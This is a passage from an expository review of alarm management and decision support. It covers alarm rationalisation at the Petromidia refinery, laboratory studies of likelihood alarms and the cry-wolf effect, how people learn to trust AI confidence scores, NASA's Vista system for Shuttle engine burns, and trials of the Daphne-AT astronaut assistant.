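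Reductions on this scale are possible in working plants. Emerson (2026), which sells control systems, reports that the Petromidia refinery in Romania used its software to cut alarms from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. A fairly small number of alarms had caused much of the load. Engineers used the software to find the alarms that sounded most often, those that never cleared and those that repeated in sequence, then checked proposed changes against past plant data.

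Emerson is describing its own product here, and it presents the result too favorably. It says the new rate of about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes is within recommended limits, but the same document gives EEMUA's limit for steady operation as one. The new rate would be acceptable after an upset, but the monthly totals are for normal operation. It is also above three per ten minutes, the level at which a plant should take action according to a table of typical targets that Emerson itself distributes.

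Fifty thousand alarms a month is about 12 every ten minutes across the refinery, so a rate of 3.5 per operator implies three or four operators on duty. At the earlier rate of two million a month, each operator would have received around 140 every ten minutes on an ordinary day. Nobody can read alarms at that speed for long, so the operators must have been ignoring most of them already, and the number they considered probably fell by much less than 95%.

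A lower alarm count also doesn't establish that operators now make better decisions. Engineers can reduce alarms by removing false and useless ones, which raises the share that point to a real problem. They can also move the trigger points further from normal, which delays some warnings and eliminates others. A monthly total doesn't distinguish between these changes. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies struggle to make cuts of this size while preserving operators' grasp of the plant. Emerson gives no figures for how quickly operators at Petromidia find faults, how many they miss or how often they choose the wrong response. One way to get these figures would be to run the refinery's past upsets in a simulator, with the old alarms and then the new ones, and score what the operators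 do.

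## Laboratory tests of alarms that state how likely a fault is

Limiting alarm rates gives operators less to read but does not help them judge the remaining alarms. Most alarm systems give the same signal whether a fault is nearly certain or barely possible. A likelihood alarm has several levels, each indicating a different probability that the fault is real. Psychologists have tested such alarms since the 1980s, mostly on students in simulated plants and cockpits. They hoped to counter the cry-wolf effect, in which people who get many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all.

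### The cry-wolf effect

People tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms prove true, a habit known as probability matching. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, give the example of a system whose alarms are real 80% of the time and whose operator will tend to acknowledge about four in five. If nothing distinguishes the real alarms from the false ones, answering four in five at random is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while answering every alarm is right 80% of the time.

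*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments with 256 people in all. In the first, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant, which meant subtracting one number from another, while an alarm system checked about six containers of product a minute. When a red light came on, the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Everyone had the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and gave a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the base rate of faults, from about 5% to 82%, so the share of alarms that were real (the positive predictive value) ranged from 10% to 90%.

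Students ended up answering about 16% of the alarms when 10% were real, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were real. Individual students used different strategies, although the averages look like probability matching, which means answering about the same share of alarms as are real. Among the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. In an older experiment by Bliss and others, which Manzey and colleagues cite, most people did match, and only about 10% answered all or none of the alarms.

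Many of the students who ignored the alarms were right to do so. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so an alarm was worth answering only if it was more likely real than false. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the orders, which earned points too. The cry-wolf effect is more dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault usually does far more harm than a needless response.

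### The first likelihood alarm

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that indicate how likely a fault is. In their experiment, the operator's main task was tracking, or using a control to keep a moving marker on target. The operator also had to decide whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" condition, the equivalent of a fault, or from normal operation. Software estimated how likely a signal was, and the alarm presented that estimate with colors in one version and synthesized speech in the other.

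The alarm had four levels. Two were alerts of different strength, and the other two split the usual all-clear into a more certain and a less certain version. Clark and Bustamante's summary is that the alarm improved performance on both tasks without demanding more attention. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe a narrower benefit, reporting that the likelihood levels made no difference to tracking and improved monitoring decisions only when tracking was difficult. The experiment introduced the idea, but it had only four participants and so is weak evidence of the idea's value.

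### When an alarm is worth answering

Whether extra levels can help depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless response and M the cost of missing a fault. Answering the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the response is needless only if the alarm is false. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. Answering is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

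p > C ÷ (C + M)

For the cooling pump, C is $20,000 and M is $980,000 (the $1 million loss minus the cost of stopping), which gives the same 2% threshold as before.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 checks and 100 of them find a real fault. A single alarm catches 90 of the faults and gives 180 false alarms, so one alarm in three is real. Engineers then split the alarm into two levels. Red covers 60 real faults and 20 false alarms, so 75% of red alarms are real. Amber covers 30 real faults and 160 false alarms, so about 16% are real. The alarm never sounds for the other ten faults. With C set at 1, the best policy and its total cost depend on M as follows.

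| Cost of a missed fault (M) | Threshold | Best policy with a single alarm | Best policy with red and amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Ignore all: cost 100 | Answer red only: cost 60 |
| 4 | 20% | Answer all: cost 220 | Answer red only: cost 180 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Answer all: cost 380 | Answer both: cost 380 |

When a missed fault costs 4 units, ignoring amber saves 160 units by avoiding 160 needless responses, but it leaves 30 more faults unanswered at a cost of 120, for a net saving of 40. When a missed fault costs 20, those 30 faults cost 600, so the operator should answer both levels and the split gains nothing. For an operator who always chooses the cheaper action, the split helps only if the threshold for responding lies between 16% and 75%, because outside that range the best response to red and amber is the same.

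Real operators might still benefit outside it. Suppose that a missed fault costs 20 and the operator matches probabilities. With the single alarm, this operator answers a third of the alarms, misses 70 faults and incurs a cost of 1,460. With red and amber alarms, the same operator answers 75% of the red ones and 16% of the amber ones, misses about 50 faults and incurs a cost of about 1,050. Persuading the operator to answer every alarm would reduce the cost further, to 380.

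### Red alarms answered, amber ones ignored

Experiments have mostly found that people respond to the levels largely in line with this arithmetic. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), 30 students flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a second screen warned of engine trouble. Each half-hour session had 18 real alarms and 82 false ones. With an ordinary alarm, all 100 looked and sounded alike. With the likelihood alarm, 16 were red and 84 were yellow; 14 of the red alarms and four of the yellow ones were real. The researchers told the students these chances beforehand.

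With the ordinary alarm, students looked into 56% of the real alarms and 54% of the false ones, as expected when nothing distinguishes them. With the likelihood alarm, they looked into 80% of the real alarms and 27% of the false ones. They therefore ignored about four faults on average, down from about eight. The likelihood alarm's advantage in catching real faults was greater when the flying was more demanding, in line with what Sorkin and colleagues found. The students answered the ordinary alarm three times as often as probability matching predicts, possibly because they lost three points for ignoring a real fault and only one for looking into a false alarm.

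Clark and Bustamante gave 40 students similar flying tasks and varied how common engine faults were. The likelihood alarm made decisions more accurate, especially when faults were rare. This is encouraging for control rooms, where faults are also rare.

A research group in Berlin used the simulated chemical plant to study how people respond to weaker alarms. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk summarize an earlier experiment in which 43% of ordinary alarms were real and people answered about 70% of them all. When the same alarms came in two levels, people answered 99% of the strong ones and 31% of the weak ones, or 47% overall. The likelihood alarm had shifted the cry-wolf effect to the weak alarms, which people were more often right to ignore.

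### How many levels?

Wiczorek and colleagues then tested whether more levels would help further. They gave each of 44 students one of three systems, all with the same sensitivity. Each system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and raised 68 alarms.

| System | Level | Alarms | Share real | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alarm levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
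| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alarm levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two alarm levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults, the errors that matter most for safety, did not differ significantly between the systems.

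The extra amber level would not have helped a perfectly rational student. Students lost two points for either kind of error, so answering an alarm was worthwhile only if it was more than 50% likely to be real. Exactly half of the amber alarms were real, so answering or ignoring them made no difference to the expected score. The best possible policy would have produced about 17 wrong decisions with either two or three levels. The response counts imply that students made about 22 with two levels and 18 with three, so the third level seems to have helped mainly by making it obvious that yellow alarms could be ignored.

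Wiczorek and colleagues noted that students with three levels treated yellow almost like the all-clear, as if they had an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. A later experiment with 60 students compared the three systems with an ordinary alarm that did have a stricter threshold. It sounded only when the evidence was at least as strong as for amber, and it gave the best results of the four. Students responded to its alarms consistently. Students and alarm together missed fewer faults than with any other system, even though the alarm did not sound for about seven of the 30 faults.

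This is a serious challenge to likelihood alarms, since it suggests that a designer could get the same benefit by raising one threshold. However, the result depends on missed faults and needless repairs costing the same. If a missed fault cost 20 times as much, someone who answered every alarm would face a cost of about 150 with the strict system and about 60 with the ordinary one. The ordinary system would then be better if people did answer all its alarms, but the experiment did not test whether higher stakes would make them do so. A likelihood alarm at least keeps the weak evidence on the screen for an operator who wants it.

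### Checking the alarm against the raw data

In most of the Berlin tests, students could only trust an alarm or ignore it, but control-room operators can usually look at other readings. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let people check each alarm against raw data, which took time from their other task. The cry-wolf effect became much smaller. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but adding another task did. The ability to check may therefore protect operators least when they are busiest, as in an alarm flood.

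Likelihood levels can help people decide which alarms to check. In one version of the chemical-plant test, people with an ordinary alarm checked 92% of the alarms before deciding. People with a likelihood alarm checked 92% of the weak alarms but only 37% of the strong ones, and acted immediately on the other strong ones. Both groups made similarly few wrong decisions, but the likelihood group completed more of its other work. The check took little effort and gave a definite answer, which is seldom true of checking a trend graph in a refinery.

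Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit with student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a small map of nearby aircraft, and an alert warned them of possible conflicts. The three-level version, which added a "traffic" warning for uncertain cases to the usual "conflict" alert, was no better overall than the two-level version. Pilots responded faster with three levels when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard, the reverse of the pattern Sorkin and colleagues reported. In a dissertation covering four experiments of this kind, Colcombe also found that likelihood alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a more sensitive threshold.

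The design of the middle level may explain the disappointing result. This level covered aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, and three miles counted as a conflict. The pilots could see these aircraft on the map and would have found them hard to judge anyway, so the warning may have added little to what they already knew.

### False alerts in air traffic control

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, in professional air traffic controllers. Controllers' computers warn them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. The researchers examined the radar tracks around 495 such alerts to work out which were real and how the controllers had responded. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. If controllers behaved like the students,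 those with more false alerts should have responded less often, or later, to the real ones.

Centers with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that responses came later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a companion paper by Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), covers five facilities and gives slightly different totals, 497 alerts and 47% false, but reaches the same conclusion.

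The controllers' situation differed from the students' in ways that could explain this. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so the alert was a backup to their own judgement, and they could check it at a glance. More than half of their alerts were real, a better record than many plant alarms have. The study compared centers as they were, so other differences, such as traffic or staffing, could have hidden a moderate cry-wolf effect. Its results give good reason to doubt that false alarms always lead people to neglect alarms, but they are less reassuring about operators who need the alarm to notice a problem.

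Some air traffic alert systems are much less reliable. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. A controller there who matched probabilities, responding to alerts only as often as they are true, would ignore nearly every alert.

### When extra levels made screening worse

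Showing likelihood levels can also do harm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to search X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with nine seconds per image. Software marked suspicious items and gave a verdict, which was either "Danger" or "Safe" in the ordinary version. The likelihood version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Each student used both versions. The software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group.

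Zhou scored performance by sensitivity, which measures how well someone tells dangerous bags from harmless ones, with zero for guessing. At 90% reliability, the software alone would have scored 2.56. Students with the ordinary alarm scored about 11% higher, but with the likelihood alarm they averaged only 1.87. They could have matched the software by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", since the likelihood alarm gave them all the information in the ordinary one and more. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion, but did not test that explanation.

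Zhou concludes that likelihood alarms suit less reliable systems and ordinary alarms suit more reliable ones. The evidence supports only part of this, because the experiment did not show an advantage for likelihood alarms at any reliability level. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. Each reliability group had only six people, so a few confused students could have caused much of the drop at 90%. The experiment suggests that more information can hurt even when people are free to ignore it, but it does not establish the level of reliability at which this happens.

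### Learning what a confidence score means

In several of these experiments, the researchers told people how often each kind of alarm was real. Operators may instead have to learn this from experience, particularly if the software's stated probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this. They showed 200 participants a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The dot counts were equal, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

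The AI was right half the time in every group. The groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
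| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of participants in that group never got reliably above chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People evidently start out believing that higher confidence means a better answer, and many find that belief hard to give up.

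Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its stated confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to how wrong the participant's expectation was. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. By the model's estimate, participants at first expected the AI to be right whenever it stated more than about 25% confidence. By the end, this cutoff had risen to about 66%, not far from the best cutoff of 75%.

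The task was easier than reading a probabilistic diagnosis, because the AI's scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped. A participant who found the right cutoff could be correct 97% of the time. Even the "standard" AI was badly calibrated in the strict sense, because its answers were almost always right when it stated 73%. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a cutoff for trusting an AI, but not that they can learn to tell a 10% risk from a 30% one, which an operator must do when the threshold for action is 20%.

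Immediate feedback also made learning easier. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and the final score depended on all of those decisions. They changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the failure.

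Control-room operators face similar delays and see far fewer examples. If an amber alarm sounds once a week, an operator needs almost a year to see 50 of them, and may never find out whether some were real. Plants could shorten this wait by recording how often each alarm level proves true and showing operators the results. Manzey and colleagues did much the same in the laboratory, where students first practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each mistake, and then saw the true figures.

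## Vista at NASA Mission Control: ranking faults and actions, and choosing what to show

A likelihood alarm shows the probability that something is wrong, but operators also need to know what is wrong and what to do about it. In the early 1990s, engineers at NASA, Stanford University and the aerospace company Rockwell built Vista, a program that ranked possible faults in the Space Shuttle's engines by probability and possible responses by expected utility. Vista also controlled how much data appeared on the screen, and its designers developed a theory of how a computer should decide how much to show.

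### An engine burn on a crowded screen

The Shuttle made its most important maneuvers in space by firing two large engines. One firing, or burn, put it into orbit, and another brought it back to Earth. Three banks of smaller thrusters handled finer movements. Flight controllers at Mission Control in Houston monitored the engines and thrusters through telemetry on tank pressures, temperatures, electrical currents and the Shuttle's change in speed.

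When a reading looked wrong during a burn, a controller might have only seconds to choose between continuing, stopping and switching to a backup configuration. According to Horvitz and Barry, continuing with a failing engine could destroy the Shuttle. Stopping too soon could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or make them miss their chance to reenter the atmosphere.

The main screen showed data on both large engines and all three banks of thrusters at once, in a fixed layout. To see trends, the controller called up a second screen filled with a table of numbers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe these displays as burdensome in a crisis, especially for new team members.

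Experienced controllers found most faults fairly easy to diagnose because the engines had plenty of sensors. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, explains that diagnosis was hard when an earlier failure had disabled many of the main sensors, which happened often, or when one engine fault complicated the diagnosis of another. A program able to reason from incomplete and conflicting readings could help most in those cases.

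### How Vista worked out what was wrong

The project began in 1991 with a prototype, Vista-I. Its successor, Vista-II, ran on live telemetry. It collected the sensor readings in a continuous cycle and sorted each one into a category such as low, nominal or high. If any reading had changed category since the last cycle, the program recalculated the probability of every fault on its list.

The calculation used a Bayesian network, also called a belief network. This is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as the pressure in a tank or the reading on a sensor, and each arrow shows that one node influences another. Every node has a table of the probability of each of its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When a new reading arrives, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the other nodes.

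The diagram reduces the number of probabilities people have to supply. Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, notes that a table covering every combination of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 yes-or-no variables, it would have more than a million entries. A network of the same 20 variables needs at most 160 probabilities if no node has more than three arrows leading into it. A later advisory system for operators of a simulated chemical plant uses the same kind of model.

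Vista's networks included broken sensors among the possible faults. In each large engine, helium pushed fuel and oxidizer out of their tanks, and two sensors measured the helium pressure. Suppose that the pressure is really low 1% of the time, that each sensor is broken 5% of the time, and that a broken sensor is equally likely to read low or normal. These figures are invented, but they show how the network reasons:

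| First sensor | Second sensor | Chance that pressure is really low |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No signal | 28% |
| Low | Low | 94% |
| Low | Normal | 1% |

In the last case the two readings cancel out, and there is a 99% chance that the sensor reading low is broken. An ordinary alarm that sounds whenever the first sensor reads low would respond the same way in all three cases.

Experienced controllers also recognize how particular sensors fail. A failing sensor may produce a regular wave, or a propellant gauge may rise when the tank can only be emptying. Horvitz and Barry built this kind of knowledge into the networks. Sorting readings into a few categories still loses detail, because a pressure slightly below the limit counts the same as one far below it. Barry and colleagues were experimenting with extra measurements of how a sensor behaved over time.

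### Bars for faults, and a diagnosis that freezes

Vista-II displayed its diagnosis as a bar chart of each fault's probability. Before any telemetry arrived, the bars showed base rates, which the designers had estimated by surveying all the controllers responsible for monitoring these burns. A shorter chart grouped related faults and showed each group's total probability.

The program displayed the short chart unless the probability of any single fault passed a threshold, in which case it displayed the full one. Controllers could adjust the threshold with a slider, which is set to 50% in a sample settings screen. At that setting, four related faults at 20% each would not have opened the full chart, even though the short one would have shown an 80% chance of trouble in that group. The controller would have had to press a button to see which faults were involved.

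The prototype had also ranked the faults by urgency in a second list, multiplying each fault's probability by the loss that a delay in dealing with it would cause. For example, a broken sensor with a probability of 70% and a loss of 1 scores 0.7, while a propellant failure with a probability of 10% and a loss of 50 scores 5 and goes to the top. Clicking on a fault in either list opened the trend graphs that controllers used to confirm it.

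The program stopped updating its probabilities and recommendations once its confidence in a diagnosis reached a second threshold, 80% in the sample settings. Barry and colleagues chose this because some faults produce a convincing pattern at first and then appear to turn into a different fault, and they considered the first pattern the better guide to the real problem.

Freezing a diagnosis makes sense for faults known to behave in this way but is risky as a general rule. Even a perfectly calibrated program would be wrong about one in five of the diagnoses it froze at 80%, and later readings could not correct them. A frozen display could encourage operators to stick with a wrong explanation, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Barry and colleagues do not report how often freezing preserved a correct diagnosis or a wrong one.

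### Four actions and the source of their values

Another chart rated four actions: continuing the burn, stopping it, switching to a backup configuration for a failed engine, or switching to one for a propellant failure. The program calculated the expected utility of each action from the fault probabilities and a set of values for the outcomes. The chart showed the results as bars, and the designers assumed that the controller would choose the highest-rated action.

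The best response also depended on the burn. Controllers used menus to enter whether the burn was critical, whether it had to reach a minimum target, and what the backup systems could still do. Each combination of settings had its own set of values, so a controller who forgot to change a menu could get the wrong advice even when the diagnosis was correct.

Engineers can also represent such a problem as an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the decision and for the value of its outcome. Vista-II's programmers had no commercial software for calculating utilities, so they wrote that code themselves.

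The values also came from the survey of controllers. Barry and colleagues describe them as the "right response" or "gut feeling" of experienced staff. A program built on such values will mostly recommend what experienced controllers would have done without it. That could help a novice, or an expert who is missing data from several sensors. But controllers who tested the program and approved of its advice were partly approving their own judgment, so their approval could not show whether the customary response was the best one.

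The designers also tried a less subjective way to value an outcome, combining separate considerations such as the importance of reaching the target speed, the risk of damage and the effect on the mission's objectives. Horvitz and Barry describe utilities based on the probability that the mission would end early or that the Shuttle would be lost. Other engineers can check these estimates more easily than a gut feeling, but someone still has to decide how much risk to the Shuttle a successful burn is worth.

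### What one more reading is worth

Early versions of Vista chose the level of detail by fairly simple rules. Experts had defined in advance what to show in each phase of a mission, and the display for an engine expanded when a fault became likely enough. Horvitz and Barry wanted a more general principle. They proposed that a computer should show a reading if the benefit to the operator's decision outweighs the harm from the delay while the operator reads it.

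They called the improvement the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI. Let D be all the data the computer holds, S the part on the screen and r an extra reading that the computer could add. The operator, who sees only S, takes the action A(S) with the highest expected utility on that evidence:

A(S) = the action a that maximizes Σ p(H | S) × u(a, H)

The computer then works out what that action is worth in the light of all the data:

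V(S) = Σ p(H | D) × u(A(S), H)

As before, the sums run over the possible states H of the system. The value of revealing r is the difference it makes:

EVRI = V(S + r) − V(S)

Suppose that a low pressure reading during a burn means either a real fault or a sensor fault, with the following utilities.

| Action | Real fault | Sensor fault |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the burn | 0 | 100 |
| Stop the burn | 70 | 60 |

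The readings on the screen imply a 60% chance of a real fault. Continuing is then worth 40 (0.4 × 100) and stopping is worth 66 (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60), so the operator stops. But the computer has one more reading, which lowers the chance of a real fault to 20%. At 20%, continuing is worth 80 and stopping is worth 62. An operator who saw the extra reading would continue, so showing it is worth 80 − 62 = 18.

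Under EVRI, a reading has value only if it changes the decision. With these utilities, continuing is better whenever the chance of a real fault is below about 36%. A reading that lowered the chance from 60% to 40% would have no value, because the operator would stop either way. A reading that lowered it from 40% to 30% would be worth 7, even though the change is half as large, because the operator would continue instead of stopping.

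Showing a true reading can even have a negative value. Suppose the screen implies a 30% chance of a real fault, so the operator continues, which is also the best action given all the data. Adding an alarming reading would raise the chance to 50%, and adding a second reading that explains the first would lower it to 20%. If the screen added only the alarming reading, the operator would stop, so showing it alone has a value of −18. The pressurizer water level at Three Mile Island was an accurate but misleading reading of this kind.

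The net version of EVRI also accounts for reading time, by replacing each utility with one that falls as the operator takes longer to act. If the delay from reading the extra item in the example lowers utility by 10 units, showing the item has a net value of 8 and the computer should show it. With a loss of 20 units, the net value is −2 and the computer should leave the item out.

A fixed penalty for delay is a simplification, because the engine keeps firing while the operator reads, and this does more harm if the fault is real. Horvitz and Barry therefore asked an expert how the risk of damaging or destroying an engine rises as a burn continues after a propellant failure. They had less information about the reading time itself. They treated it as known in their formula and hoped psychologists would find out how much extra data and clutter slow people down.

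Finding the best display also takes a lot of computation, because 30 readings allow more than a billion possible selections. Horvitz and Barry suggest evaluating readings one at a time, or comparing a few prearranged groups of data. Evaluating readings one at a time fails when two readings would change the decision only in combination, because each appears worthless alone.

### Predicting what a trainee would do

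EVRI assumes that the operator draws the same conclusions as the computer from the same data. For less expert operators, Horvitz and Barry proposed the expected value of displayed information, or EVDI, which relies on a prediction of what the operator will actually do:

EVDI = Σ p(a | S + r) × U(a, t₂) − Σ p(a | S) × U(a, t₁)

Here p(a | S) is the probability that this operator takes action a after seeing S. U(a, t) is the expected utility of that action after a delay t, given all the data. The time needed to read the screen is t₁ without the extra reading and t₂ with it. The sums run over the possible actions.

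Suppose a trainee faces the same burn. With the original screen, the trainee stops 90% of the time. The extra reading is hard to interpret, so the trainee continues only 60% of the time even when it is shown. The reading raises the expected value of the decision from 63.8 to 72.8. This gain of 9 is half the expert's, and a delay that lowers the value by 10 units would outweigh it. The computer should therefore show the reading to an expert but not to the trainee.

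That may be the better choice for a single burn, but trainees can hardly learn to use a reading they never see. Horvitz and Barry thought EVDI was best suited to training, where an instructor could use it to teach people which data matter most. They preferred EVRI for live missions because only experts made decisions there.

To predict what trainees would do, the designers asked experienced trainers to build Bayesian networks of what people at different levels of training believed about the engines. The trainers found it easiest to start from the expert network and remove the distinctions that trainees did not yet make. To get from these beliefs to actions, the designers could assume that trainees choose the action that seems best to them or, more cautiously, that the better an action seems, the more likely they are to choose it. Horvitz and Barry report that the models of trainees' beliefs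 performed like users at some level of training, but wanted studies of real users to confirm and adjust the predictions.

### Why show the readings at all?

The computer has to work out the best action before it can calculate EVRI, so it could simply display that action, such as "continue". An operator who always followed this advice would gain nothing from seeing the readings. Vista-II did display its recommendation, so the readings beside it were useful mainly to operators who might disagree with it, perhaps because they had information the program lacked.

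EVRI is poorly suited to that purpose because it is calculated from the program's own model, so a reading gets no extra value for exposing a mistake in that model. Horvitz and Barry suggest one use that would make the problem worse, in which the computer searches for the smallest set of readings that leads to the recommended action and shows only those. This display would be quick to read, but it would leave out any evidence against the recommendation unless the operator asked for more.

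Mistakes in the model were a real possibility, because Vista-II considered only the faults on its list. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, so an unforeseen fault would appear as one of the listed ones. Suppose the list has only two explanations, equally likely beforehand. One would produce the current readings once in 1,000 cases and the other once in 10,000. Both fit the readings badly, but Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 91%, which would be enough to freeze the display.

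This did not worry Barry and colleagues, who believed that engineers knew all the possible faults and valid responses in advance. Horvitz and Barry were more cautious, and wanted a future version of Vista to estimate how reliable its diagnosis was and detect when a person was likely to understand the problem better.

Howell and colleagues had objected to hiding detail because designers cannot reliably predict what an operator will need. Vista's designers answered that controllers could override any automatic choice and open any display from a menu. These options protect a controller who suspects that something is missing, but do much less for one who has no reason to look, like the operators at Three Mile Island.

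Displays that change by themselves can also slow down operators, who have to find everything again. The designers limited this problem fairly well. In the prototype, the panel for each set of engines grew or shrank but kept its place relative to the others, and Vista-II swapped summary and detailed displays in the same spot on the screen. Horvitz and Barry still listed how much shifting layouts hinder operators among the questions for psychologists to answer.

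The prototype for the next version, Vista-III, used EVRI to highlight important readings in color and left the rest on the screen. This is safer than hiding data, because an error in the model would misdirect the operator's attention but leave the evidence visible. It also saves less time, since an operator who still reads everything is no faster than before. Horvitz and Barry did not yet know how much color would help.

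### Popular with controllers, but never compared

Horvitz and colleagues report that NASA's propulsion team reviewed the Vista prototype with enthusiasm. While Vista-II was still being certified for Mission Control, Barry and colleagues wrote that its probabilities and utilities worked "extremely well" in rigorous tests. According to Horvitz and Barry, it went into service in 1993, and both experts and trainees were enthusiastic about its recommendations and its control of the display.

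These three papers include no experiment in which controllers handled the same faults with and without Vista, and no figures for how quickly controllers acted, how often they chose the right response or how well calibrated the probabilities were. The designers were describing their own system, and users' enthusiasm is weak evidence of better decisions, as the NRC's test of filtered alarms showed.

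Vista seems to have been useful enough to keep. Haddawy wrote in 1999 that Mission Control had used it for several years and that NASA's software developers were building its ideas into programs for a new control center. He does not say whether controllers ever used EVRI-based highlighting during a mission.

Pathfinder, a related medical program that Horvitz also worked on, was better tested than Vista. It used a Bayesian network to help pathologists identify 76 diseases from samples of lymph-node tissue. Haddawy cites a 1997 evaluation in which pathologists made significantly more correct diagnoses with the program than without it. This is good evidence that a probabilistic diagnosis can help specialists. However, pathologists have more time to study a slide than flight controllers have during an engine burn, so the result is little help in judging how such a program would affect decisions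 that take seconds, or whether a computer should choose what is on the screen.

### Daphne-AT and the one-page chart

Later research has tried to give astronauts some of the help that Mission Control provides, because a message to Mars and its reply can take up to 45 minutes, too long to wait if carbon dioxide is building up in the cabin. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of NASA's work, describes a seven-month trial on the International Space Station in which crews managed two systems with planning and diagnostic software. On the one system whose true state the researchers could check, crew and software together succeeded 88% of the time. This is encouraging for a system with 70 detectable faults, but the rate alone does not show how much the software contributed.

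A team at Texas A&M University made a more direct comparison with Daphne-AT, an assistant that helps astronauts deal with faults in life-support equipment. It receives live telemetry and queries a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about components, their faults and the procedures for fixing them (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*). If carbon dioxide rises and oxygen falls, for example, Daphne-AT searches for faults known to cause that pattern and offers the matching procedure.

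*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 12 people with a background in science or engineering. Each tried to fix five simulated faults with the assistant and five without it.

| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 46 | 66 | 0.002 |
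| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

The gain in faults resolved is large for such a small study. The evidence on situation awareness is much weaker because the result narrowly missed statistical significance and relied on self-ratings, which are a poor measure of what people know.

The team then tried Daphne-AT in HERA, a mock spacecraft at Johnson Space Center where crews of four live for 45 days. These participants were engineers, pilots and other professionals. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants over a year of missions, and Texas A&M Engineering gives a total of eight crews. This time the assistant did not significantly change how long people took to resolve faults.

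Daniel Selva, who leads the project, offered several explanations in a 2025 interview with the podcast network TWiT. The HERA crews were more experienced and had weeks to learn the equipment, while the laboratory sessions lasted about two hours. When working without Daphne-AT, the laboratory participants had a manual of about ten pages, while the HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, based on those used on the space station, that matched each pattern of readings to a likely fault and a procedure.

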